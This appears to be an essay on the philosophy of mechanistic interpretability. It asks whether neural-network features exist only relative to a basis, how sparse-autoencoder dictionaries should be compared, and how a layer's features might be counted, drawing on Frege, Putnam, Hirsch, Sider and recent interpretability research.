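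To separate the explanations, researchers could take the latents that differ between two runs, replace them with rotated combinations within the same subspace, and retrain only the encoder. If the error and sparsity stay the same for many rotations, the SAE's objective has no unique solution in that subspace. If one choice is clearly better and most runs miss it, the disagreement comes from training. To test for violated assumptions, researchers could change the SAE's size, sparsity or design to suit the data and check whether the runs then agree. They would also need to vary the order of the data.

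Even exactly equal reconstruction would not show which directions the later layers use. Lim and colleagues point out that matching activations don't establish that causal roles match, so researchers would have to change the activations along each candidate direction and measure how the model's behavior changes.

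## What it means to exist relative to a basis

When two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, a feature may seem to exist only relative to a basis. This claim can mean at least three things.

On the notational reading, a feature's coordinates depend on the axes, which is true but trivial. The direction for "is in French" has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) on one set of axes and (1, 0) on another, just as a distance can be written as about 5 miles or 8 kilometres.

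On the relational reading, a direction counts as a feature because of how the activations relate to something else, such as the weights applied to them or the inputs that produce them. On the no-fact reading, a direction counts as a feature only because an analyst chose it, so an analyst who chose differently would not be mistaken.

The word "feature" adds to the confusion because it is used for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists these four uses and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. For a feature that represents French text, the vehicle is a direction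 in the network and the content is the property of being in French. The dispute is about vehicles, because whether a sentence is in French does not depend on the network's axes.

### The comparison with velocity

Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both velocities are real and measurable, and neither is the one true velocity. We choose the reference frame, but we can still be wrong about the passenger's velocity relative to it.

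The relational reading treats features the same way. We can choose which later layer to ask about, but the weights determine which directions affect it, and we can be wrong about which directions those are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar view of explanations in general. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once we specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, finding the best one is an objective problem. The answer may be unique, up to symmetries such as rotation. If it isn't, the paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations. So being free to choose the question isn't enough for the no-fact reading, which also requires that nothing constrain the answer.

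The comparison with velocity is imperfect. We can convert a velocity relative to the train into one relative to the ground by adding the train's velocity, but knowing which directions matter for one layer doesn't tell us which matter for another. The laws of physics are also the same in all steadily moving frames. In a network, the layers that actually come next deserve more attention than others we could attach, because they produce the output.

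### Four thought experiments

The first case is a network and its rotated twin, which computes the same function. A researcher finds that the direction for French in the original is (0.6, 0.8). A colleague uses those numbers in the twin, where the directions for French and dogs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so measures 0.6 times the French strength plus 0.8 times the dog strength. The colleague has made a mistake, even though the numbers for a direction depend on the choice of coordinates, so the twin doesn't support the no-fact reading.

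Suppose a layer's activations form a perfectly round Gaussian cloud in three dimensions, and the next layer has two ReLU neurons with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). No statistic of the activations singles out these two directions, but the next layer's output depends on them and is never affected by changes along (0, 0, 1). Someone who reserves "feature" for directions that stand out in the data will say that the first layer has none. Someone who calls the two weight directions features disagrees only about the word, since both can agree on what affects the output.

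Without the ReLU, the next matrix could undo any invertible change to the two readings, so any pair of directions spanning the same plane would work equally well. A later layer therefore singles out individual directions only if something, such as the ReLU, acts on each reading separately.

For the third experiment, suppose two networks have identical activations but different later layers. This resembles an example in Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, in which ten ReLU neurons approximate x². A smaller version uses three neurons, which compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). For x = 3, their values are (3, 2, 1). With output weights (1, 2, 2), the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and the network correctly squares every whole number from 0 to 3. With output weights (1, 1, 1), the outputs for 1, 2 and 3 are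 the triangular numbers 1, 3 and 6.

Any method that uses only the activations must give the same answer for both networks, although one uses the direction (1, 2, 2) and the other uses (1, 1, 1). Chughtai and Bushnaq describe this as a difference between features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which its computations use. Activations can also have statistical structure that the model doesn't use. If a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, the curve will show up in the activations even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated.

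A commenter on the post replied that researchers can change the activations along a candidate direction and see whether the output responds as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that this may not distinguish the right direction from one close to it. In the network that computes squares, (1, 1, 1) is only about 16° from the right direction, so moving along it has 96% as much effect. More tests would expose the error. For example, moving along (−2, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), also changes the output, which it wouldn't if (1, 1, 1) were the only direction that mattered. However, all these tests use the later layer, so they support the relational reading.

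Finally, suppose the inputs change but the network doesn't. In ordinary text, French and dogs are independent and fairly rare, so most nonzero activations lie along one of their two directions. On a website for French dog breeders, where both might always be present at equal strength, all the activations would lie on the line through (−0.2, 1.4), the sum of the two directions. The best sparse dictionary would then need only one direction.

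Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the features SAEs find depend heavily on the SAEs' training data. They see this as a problem, because they expect a model to have a true set of features that doesn't depend on the data used to study it. On the relational reading, SAE dictionaries trained on two different sets of texts can each be correct about their own data, but it would be a mistake to assume that either gives the directions that later layers use. Retraining the network itself on the second set of texts could change its weights, and with them the features that its later layers use.

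None of the four cases supports the no-fact reading. A better candidate is the space of queries and keys inside an attention head without rotary embeddings, where any invertible change of basis applied to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. If the queries and keys were also spread evenly in all directions, and the weights acted the same way on every direction, no fact would make it right or wrong to label one axis "French".

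### One layer read in two ways

The weights that read a layer need not share a basis either. In *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space spanned by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about particular animals. Others read the attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal might bother people with allergies.

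Suppose that in two dimensions, size has the direction (1, 0), furriness has (0, 1) and "bear" has (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is "bear" at strength 5, and it is also size 3 plus furriness 4. Each description accounts for the whole vector, so adding them gives (6, 8), twice the actual vector. Halving all the strengths would fix the sum, but the strengths would no longer equal the values that the circuits read.

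If we describe the model using only animals, a circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections. If we use only attributes, a circuit that reads "elephant" has 50. Bushnaq concludes that both the animals and the attributes are features of the model, although together they don't form a dictionary for its activations.

Some commenters objected that the attributes are the real units and an animal is only a common combination of them. For instance, if an elephant and a rabbit had exactly the same attributes, the model could not represent them as different animals. Bushnaq accepts that animals can't be separated from their attributes in this scheme. But he replies that some combinations are still special because circuits read them, and that a graph built from attributes would make those circuits very hard to recognize. One could also call the neurons the basic units, since every feature is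 a combination of them, but nobody thinks that this is enough to understand the model.

The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq only guesses that such cases are common. If he is right, features are relative to particular circuits and no single basis is correct for the whole layer, though this would still be a fact about the weights.

### Is there one true decomposition?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends realism about features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks that generalize well contain "ur-explanations", idealized accounts of how the networks' internal computations produce their outputs, and that researchers should try to extract these accounts.

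Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which holds that successful new predictions would be a miracle if our best theories were far from the truth. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be very surprising if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations well at every layer, and the activations pass causal tests, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

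The argument gives some reason to believe that networks have structure to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to support. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts match the real ones at each layer. A description in a rotated basis predicts the same vectors, so this measure can't favour one basis over another.

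They also count activations as representing a property only if the activations carry information about it, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model mistake an input for one with the property. Requiring use would exclude many directions, but in Bushnaq's example, both the animals and the attributes could pass all three tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. It cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without that definition, it is also hard to test whether exactly one description is correct.

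Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be one step in a mechanism, while the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what researchers want to know. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's real structure.

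The strongest reply is that different levels don't compete. One can accept both neurons and ion channels and still believe each level has one correct decomposition. Two bases for the same layer are at the same level, so the biological examples don't show that both are acceptable. A realist can add that when a decomposition reliably supports interventions, the best explanation is that it matches the network's causal structure. In any case, this kind of pluralism doesn't imply the no-fact reading, because an analyst can be wrong about whether a decomposition supports an intervention.

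Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) against a more specific kind of realism, the hypothesis that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. He accepts that many features are directions but thinks a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In small Pythia models, for example, he found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested a more specific role, so a single label based on those texts would have missed how the network used them in these sentences.

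Smith also argues that some knowledge may not have a direction. The chess program AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep. The program would represent its decision but perhaps none of the reasons for it. In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He emphasized a regress argument, that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how that feature comes to respond to the concept.

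A defender could answer that a feature only stores the result of an earlier computation, and that later layers can use the result without repeating the computation. This stops the regress, but it means that a list of features is not a full explanation. Another commenter objected that current methods can't distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of one-dimensional features would count against the hypothesis, and cited evidence of features with more than one dimension.

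### What each kind of privilege supports

Architectural privilege supports the relational reading because the neuron axes are special relative to an operation such as ReLU. Statistical privilege also supports it, but there the relation is to an input distribution and a chosen statistic.

Training-induced privilege is a relation between the trained weights and the axes that the optimizer used. If we rotate a finished model, its outlier dimensions no longer align with its stored coordinates, but it still computes the same function. The alignment therefore reflects how the model was trained, but we don't need it to explain the model's outputs.

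Only analyst-relative bases can support the no-fact reading, and they don't always do so. One dictionary describes coloured shapes with six latents and a larger one uses nine, and this is a fact about the network, the data and the settings. The no-fact reading applies if someone then claims that the nine are the network's features when only the choice of settings favours them over the six.

### What measurement would leave open

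Some disputes between realists and instrumentalists, who treat features as tools for prediction and control, are about what experiments will find. Smith pointed out in 2024 that the stronger hypotheses seem to predict that a large enough or well-tuned SAE will converge on a fixed set of features, but he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Song and colleagues have since used SAEs of the right size to recover most of the known directions in artificial data. Further experiments could show how far this result extends to real networks.

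A realist and an instrumentalist could agree on every weight, every activation and the effect of every intervention, and still disagree about what simplicity shows. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest that the model's features are those that give the simplest graph of its whole computation, with the fewest connections. Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles. A later neuron that responds to anything red needs one connection from a "red" node, but two if the nodes are "red square" and "red circle". A neuron that responds only to red squares needs one connection from a "red square" node, but two from separate "red" and "square" nodes. Which graph is simpler depends on which neurons the network has, so the realist and the instrumentalist can both count the connections and get the same answer.

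The realist would say that the simpler graph shows the parts the network really has. The instrumentalist would say that the graph is easier to use, and that calling its nodes real adds nothing. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post leaned towards the instrumentalist view, suggesting that it can be useful to break features down differently from the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the neuron basis already does this, and represents the activations perfectly. The commenter answered that concepts are much harder to read off the neurons, and that it doesn't matter whether a model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", partly because one can work out the effects of "red" from those of "red square" and "red circle". Ease of understanding is a good reason to prefer one description to another, but it doesn't settle whether the description's parts are real.

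The disagreement between realists and instrumentalists is clearest when two graphs are equally good explanations of a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. A realist could say that only what the two explanations share is real, or that one is correct but nobody can find out which. An instrumentalist would say there is nothing left to discover. If the explanations also contained different numbers of features, the realist and the instrumentalist would disagree about whether the network has a definite number of features. Hilary Putnam and Eli Hirsch have debated this kind of question about objects in general.

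## Counting a network's features

Researchers can train dictionaries of very different sizes on the same layer. Even a better method couldn't determine how many features the layer has until we define what counts as a feature.

### A number belongs to a concept

The logician Gottlob Frege argued in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884) that a statement of number is an assertion about a concept. The same soldiers can be correctly counted as "four companies" or "500 men", depending on whether the concept is "company" or "man". The clearest case is zero. "Venus has 0 moons" means that nothing falls under the concept "moon of Venus". It can't describe any moons, because there are none.

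A concept used for counting has to settle what counts as one item. Kremer (2008), in a review of an English translation of *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, explains this with Frege's example of the German word "Zahl" ("number"), which has four letters but only one syllable. The concepts "letter" and "syllable" each divide the word into separate items, none of which is part of another.

This does not make numbers subjective. Frege points out that the relation between the concepts "whale" and "mammal" is objective, so a statement about a concept can be objective too. Numbers assigned to concepts also exclude one another, as colours do, so one concept can't have both the number four and the number 500.

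The question "How many features does this layer have?" is therefore incomplete until we say when two features are the same. Kremer mentions that Frege considered a similar criterion for directions, by which two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. This works partly because if line a is parallel to b, and b to c, then a is parallel to c.

Researchers often treat two SAE latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, but this rule is not transitive. Suppose three latents lie at 0°, 40° and 80°. Neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.77, so the middle one counts as the same as each of the others. But the outer two have a cosine of 0.17, so they count as different. The rule is good enough for measuring how well two dictionaries agree, but it doesn't determine how many distinct features these three latents represent.

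Frege also considered the objection that the number of people belonging to the German Empire changes every year, although the concept seems to stay the same. He answered that the concept contains time as a variable. Once the date is fixed, as in "person belonging to the German Empire at the start of 1883, Berlin time", the number never changes. "Feature of layer 8" similarly does not specify the dataset, the permitted error or the number of features that may be active at once. If we specify all of these, the smallest dictionary that meets them has a definite size, even if nobody can compute it.

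### Three objects or seven

In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Hilary Putnam argued that the number of objects in a world depends on how we describe it. His example is a world with three individuals, a, b and c. One logician, whom Putnam associates with Rudolf Carnap, counts three objects. Another, a "Polish logician", believes that any two or more things have a sum, which is a further object. He adds a + b, a + c, b + c and a + b + c, for a total of seven. By this method, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects.

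Putnam held that asking how many objects there really are makes no sense until we choose how to use words such as "object", and that the question then has a clear answer.

Frege's point does not fully explain this case. An officer who counts companies agrees that there are also men, but the first logician denies that there are any sums, rather than just leaving them out of his count. "Object" is also supposed to be a completely general concept, so the two logicians seem to disagree about what exists.

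Putnam's thesis about such cases is called conceptual relativity. In an introduction to his thought, Wagner presents it as the view that the same aspect of reality can have equivalent descriptions. These descriptions have the same content and explanatory power, and we can translate each into the other, but they are not synonymous.

For example, suppose a brown dog and a green turtle are in a room. Someone who believes in sums can truthfully say, "There is something here that is partly brown and partly green." Someone who doesn't can translate this as "There are things here, at least one of them partly brown and at least one partly green." Both sentences are true in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that a single thing has both colours. Conversely, when someone who doesn't believe in sums says, "There are exactly three objects," someone who does can translate this as "Exactly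 three objects have no smaller parts."

### Quantifier variance

Eli Hirsch developed a related thesis, quantifier variance, about the expression "there is", which logicians call a quantifier. Hirsch and Warren distinguish two versions of the thesis in *Quantifier Variance*.

Modest quantifier variance is the view that many possible languages have an expression that plays the logical role of "there is" but differs from ours in meaning. An expression plays this role if it satisfies two rules. From "a is F", we can infer "there is an F". And if a conclusion that doesn't mention a follows from "a is F", with no other assumptions about a, it also follows from "there is an F". These rules don't settle whether "there is a sum of a and b" is true.

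Two such languages are equivalent if every sentence in one has a counterpart in the other that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Strong quantifier variance adds that neither of two equivalent languages describes reality better, though there can be practical reasons to prefer one.

The argument for the modest version relies on charity in interpretation. Words get their meanings from use, so we should interpret people in the way that makes the best sense of what they say, which usually means treating their considered statements as true. If the Polish logician consistently says that there are seven objects, we should take him to be speaking a language in which this is true, so the two logicians mean different things and don't actually disagree.

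Conceptual relativity and quantifier variance differ mainly in what their proponents concluded about realism. Putnam at first thought conceptual relativity was incompatible with metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world has a fixed structure independent of our descriptions. According to Wagner, Putnam later accepted that it was compatible with one form of that view. Hirsch and Warren deny that quantifier variance threatens realism at all. Inventing the concept of a planet, for example, did not bring planets into existence.

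Hirsch also thinks that many questions about what exists have a definite answer in English. English speakers say that there are trout and turkeys but no "trout-turkeys", objects made up of a trout and a turkey. On his view, they are right, and a philosopher who says otherwise in English is wrong.

### Whether one language fits the world better

David Lewis, who believed in sums, thought that "exists" could have only one meaning, so he would have said that Putnam's world contains seven objects. He also thought that some properties are more natural than others, in that sharing them makes things genuinely similar. Two electrons are alike because they have the same charge, but an electron and a teapot are not alike merely because each is "an electron or a teapot".

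Theodore Sider extended this idea to the meaning of "there is". In *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance* (2023), he accepts that "there is" could have many meanings, and that people speak truly when they say there are chairs. But he thinks one of these meanings matches the structure of the world better than the rest. He calls a language that uses this meaning Ontologese, and says that debates about what really exists take place in that language.

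Hirsch and Warren answer with a dilemma for philosophers who disagree about what exists "in reality". If the disputed sentences have clear truth conditions, we can again charitably interpret each philosopher as speaking truly in a different language. If they don't, the dispute was unclear from the start.

The dilemma is strongest against someone who says only that a special meaning exists but can't explain what it would be. It does not show that equivalent descriptions must be equally good. Two theories can be true in the same circumstances even if one uses simple properties and the other uses strange combinations of them. Sider can say that the simpler theory explains more, while Hirsch would treat its simplicity as a practical advantage. They disagree about whether an explanation can be better because it fits the world, or only because it is easier for people to use.

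### The collapse argument

Another objection is that quantifier variance is logically impossible. Rossberg argues in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance* (2008) that Hirsch's proposal leads to inconsistency, and Bob Hale and Crispin Wright defended a similar argument.

Suppose one language contains both logicians' versions of "there is", which we can write as ∃₃ and ∃₇. The second logician says that there is a sum of two individuals:

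1. ∃₇x (x is a sum)
2. s is a sum (giving the sum a temporary name, s)
3. ∃₃x (x is a sum)

The last step follows from the rule that lets us infer "there is an F" from "a is F". The same reasoning works in reverse, so the two expressions seem to be equivalent after all.

Jared Warren replied that the argument confuses using a sentence with talking about it. Hirsch and Warren imagine a language like English except that "dog" means shark. We can agree that "dogs live in the water" is true in that language without concluding that dogs live in the water. The first logician can likewise agree that "s is a sum" is true in the second logician's language without accepting it in his own, where s doesn't name anything. The two expressions do collapse if someone puts them into one language and applies the rules to every name. But this shows only that no single language can keep them distinct under those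 rules, and quantifier variance is about different languages.

Cian Dorr proposed a version that doesn't mix the languages. It treats the meaning of "there is" as a function from concepts to propositions, which turns the concept of being a sum into the proposition that there is a sum. The two logicians' functions are T (for three) and S (for seven). If T obeys the first logical rule, being a sum entails T(sum). If S obeys the second, anything that being a sum entails also follows from S(sum), so S(sum) entails T(sum). Swapping T and S in the argument shows that T(sum) also entails S(sum).

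Sider rejects Hirsch's conclusion but offers a reply on Hirsch's behalf. He suggests that T only has to obey the first rule for concepts of things that the first logician recognizes. Someone who believes in particles but not in chairs can still say that some particles are arranged like a chair and that, in their sense, there are no chairs, so for them, being a chair does not entail that there is a chair.

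A drawback of this reply is that only the most inclusive meaning of "there is" would fully satisfy both rules, so the languages would not be logically on a par. Sider answers that this isn't the kind of privilege that ontologists argue about. The most inclusive language can describe every arrangement, but that doesn't show that everything it counts really exists. Similarly, we can make every distinction with a list that includes every combination of features, but this is no reason to think that every combination is itself a feature.

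### Three directions in a plane

Suppose all of a layer's activation vectors lie in a plane. Most inputs produce the zero vector. The others have exactly one of three features, at some positive strength, along directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can count several things here:

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Dimensions that the activations span | 2 |
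| Directions in the smallest dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly, with at most one positive strength | 3 |
| Directions we get by adding one or more of the three unit vectors | 6 |
| Ways to choose one or more of the three features | 7 |
| All directions in the plane | Infinitely many |

The last two ways of counting combinations differ because vectors can cancel. For example, w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so each pair adds up to a new direction opposite the third feature, but all three add up to zero, which leaves nothing for later layers to detect. The Polish logician, by contrast, counts the sum of all three individuals as an additional object.

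A researcher who says that the layer has three features can accept that the plane has two dimensions and that w₁ + w₂ points in some direction. Both sides can agree on which directions there are while disagreeing about which to call features, so the dispute is closer to Frege's companies and men than to Putnam's three or seven objects. Quantifier variance becomes relevant only if someone denies that there are combinations of features. Otherwise, both sides already use "there is" in the same way, and the collapse argument doesn't apply.

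Whether a network has more features than dimensions also depends on which concept of a feature is used. In this example, it does if features are dictionary directions, but not if they are dimensions. If features are all possible combinations, the claim is true of almost any layer and therefore not very informative. *Toy Models of Superposition* avoided this problem by supplying five separate numbers as inputs and calling those the features.

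### Which counts say the same thing

A description with three features can be translated into one with seven, and vice versa. For example, "features 1 and 2 are both present" becomes "the combination of 1 and 2 is present". Listing seven items instead of three adds no predictions about the activations.

The counts of two dimensions and three directions can't be translated into each other. A round cloud in the plane also has two dimensions but no special directions, so we can't infer the three directions from the number of dimensions. The three-direction description also predicts that every nonzero activation will lie along w₁, w₂ or w₃. An activation of (0, 1) would refute that prediction, but the activations would still span two dimensions.

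A change of basis is different because it loses no information. We can state the prediction about the three directions in the original coordinates, or rotate everything and state it in the new ones. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent even by Hirsch's strict standard.

But every basis gives the same counts. Each basis for the plane has two directions, and the activations lie along three rays whichever basis we use, so changing the basis can't turn two features into three. Even if the choice of axes is conventional, the number of features may not be.

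### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of a dictionary can lose information. Suppose we describe the plane with a dictionary that contains only w₁ and w₂, and allow only positive strengths. This dictionary reconstructs the first two features exactly, but w₃ points away from both w₁ and w₂, so the best reconstruction of an input with feature 3 is zero. If the features are equally common and always have strength 1, the average squared error on nonzero inputs is 1/3, compared with zero for the three-direction dictionary. No other pair of directions does better if only one can be active at a time.

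This dictionary gives the same description to an input with feature 3 and an input with no features. It therefore can't express everything the larger one can, so the two are not equivalent languages, and strong quantifier variance gives no reason to treat them as equally good. If a later neuron responds to feature 3, replacing the activations with their two-direction reconstructions will also change what the network does.

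Choosing between dictionaries of different sizes is therefore partly an empirical matter. When Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, the reconstructions usually improved, which a change of notation could not have caused. But although we can measure each dictionary's error and how many active directions it uses, we can't measure how much error we should accept to use one fewer active direction.

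The closest parallel to Putnam's example is a pair of dictionaries that both reconstruct the data exactly, such as the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes. We can translate "the 'blue square' latent is active" as "the 'blue' and 'square' latents are both active", and we can translate the other eight combinations in the same way.

Now suppose the data contain no green circles, so the larger dictionary has only eight latents. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but they differ on new inputs. If the network represents a green circle by adding its directions for "green" and "circle", the six-latent dictionary will reconstruct it perfectly. The eight-latent dictionary, with one latent active at a time, must use a latent such as "green square". If the colour and shape directions are all perpendicular and of length 1, this captures only a quarter of the vector's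 squared length.

We can test which dictionary predicts better by showing the network a green circle. If the activation is the sum of the "green" and "circle" directions, the six-latent dictionary predicted it correctly. If the network uses an unrelated direction, the six-latent dictionary will fail too and need another latent. Two dictionaries can match on every training example without being equivalent, because equivalent dictionaries must agree in all possible circumstances.

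If the data include all nine combinations and both dictionaries are exact, the activations alone may not favour either dictionary. On the relational view of features, the layers that read the activations might still favour one. If they don't, counting six features or nine is a free choice of the kind Putnam described.

### Description length

One might try to settle on a single count by choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary plus the number needed to describe all the activations with it.

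Suppose each number takes 10 bits. Describing each nonzero activation by its two coordinates takes 20 bits and requires no dictionary. We can ignore zero vectors because they take the same number of bits under either scheme. A dictionary of three directions takes 60 bits, but each activation then needs only 10 bits for its strength and about 1.6 to identify the active direction. This saves about 8.4 bits per activation, so the dictionary gives a shorter total description once there are at least eight nonzero activations.

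This is a good argument for counting three directions, because whether they shorten the description depends on the data. If the activations formed a round cloud, describing most of them would take two strengths, and the three-direction dictionary would make the description longer.

However, the method doesn't always give one answer. Suppose features 1 and 2 sometimes occur together, always at equal strength. With three directions, each of these inputs needs two strengths, or 20 bits. Adding a fourth direction for the combination takes 20 bits, but each such input then needs only one strength, which saves 10 bits. Specifying which case has occurred can take the same number of bits under both schemes. Three directions therefore give the shorter description if the combination occurs once, and four do if it occurs three or more times. If it occurs exactly twice, the totals are equal.

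The same problem arises at a realistic scale. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a new direction would take 40,960 bits to describe. If it saved 10 bits each time it was active, it would have to be active more than 4,096 times to be worth adding. A combination that occurs on one input in a million would appear about 1,000 times in a billion activation vectors, and about 8,000 times in 8 billion. The larger sample would therefore add one feature to the count, even though the network had not changed.

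We could avoid this by describing the network's computation instead of a sample of its activations, since the weights stay the same however much data we collect. Chughtai and Bushnaq, for example, propose looking for the simplest graph that describes the computation. But we would still have to decide how much each node and connection adds to the graph's complexity.

Description length also depends on the language used. If the language already has a short code for "features 1 and 2 at equal strength", adding the fourth direction takes almost no extra bits. Algorithmic information theory shows that this dependence is limited, since for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount. This is because we can always include a program that translates from one language to the other. With enough data, a saving of 8.4 bits on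 every activation will outweigh this difference, but a saving of 10 bits on a few rare inputs may not. Description length can therefore rule out some counts decisively without settling whether to count rare features.

### Natural features

Lewis faced a similar problem in his theory of the laws of nature. He proposed that the laws belong to the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. But we can make any system look simple by inventing a single word that covers its whole content. He therefore required the system to use words for natural properties. If some features of a network were more natural than others, we could use naturalness to choose a language for describing the network.

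It is hard to say what makes a feature natural. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the most basic properties. If we start from the physical parts of a computer, or from the network's arithmetic, the value of one neuron has a shorter definition than a direction that mixes hundreds of neurons. By this standard, a polysemantic neuron would be more natural than a direction that responds only to Korean text.

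Ranking the properties a network might represent by how natural they seem doesn't rank the directions it uses to represent them. "Dog" seems more natural than "dog or teapot", but "dog" and each individual breed all seem fairly natural, and a network could use one direction for all dogs or a separate direction for each breed.

Sider's privileged meaning of "there is" would be even less help. He thinks that only things without smaller parts exist in this sense, though he is tentatively inclined to add sets. If computers don't exist in this sense, we can hardly use it to count the features inside one.

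It would be more useful to count the directions that the network's later operations treat as units. This standard fits the relational reading and can give a definite number even when no single dictionary fits the whole layer. In Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes, the layer has 50 dimensions and 1,050 directions that circuits read, and these numbers don't conflict.

"Feature" may also be a vague word. Sider suggests that ordinary and mathematical terms such as "number" could be highly indeterminate, although some statements using them are true on every acceptable reading. In the plane, "the layer has more than one feature" is true on every row of the table, while "the layer has exactly three features" is true on only one. Similarly, if one layer needs more directions than another across a wide range of errors, levels of sparsity and samples, researchers can reasonably say that it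 has more features without agreeing on how many either layer has.
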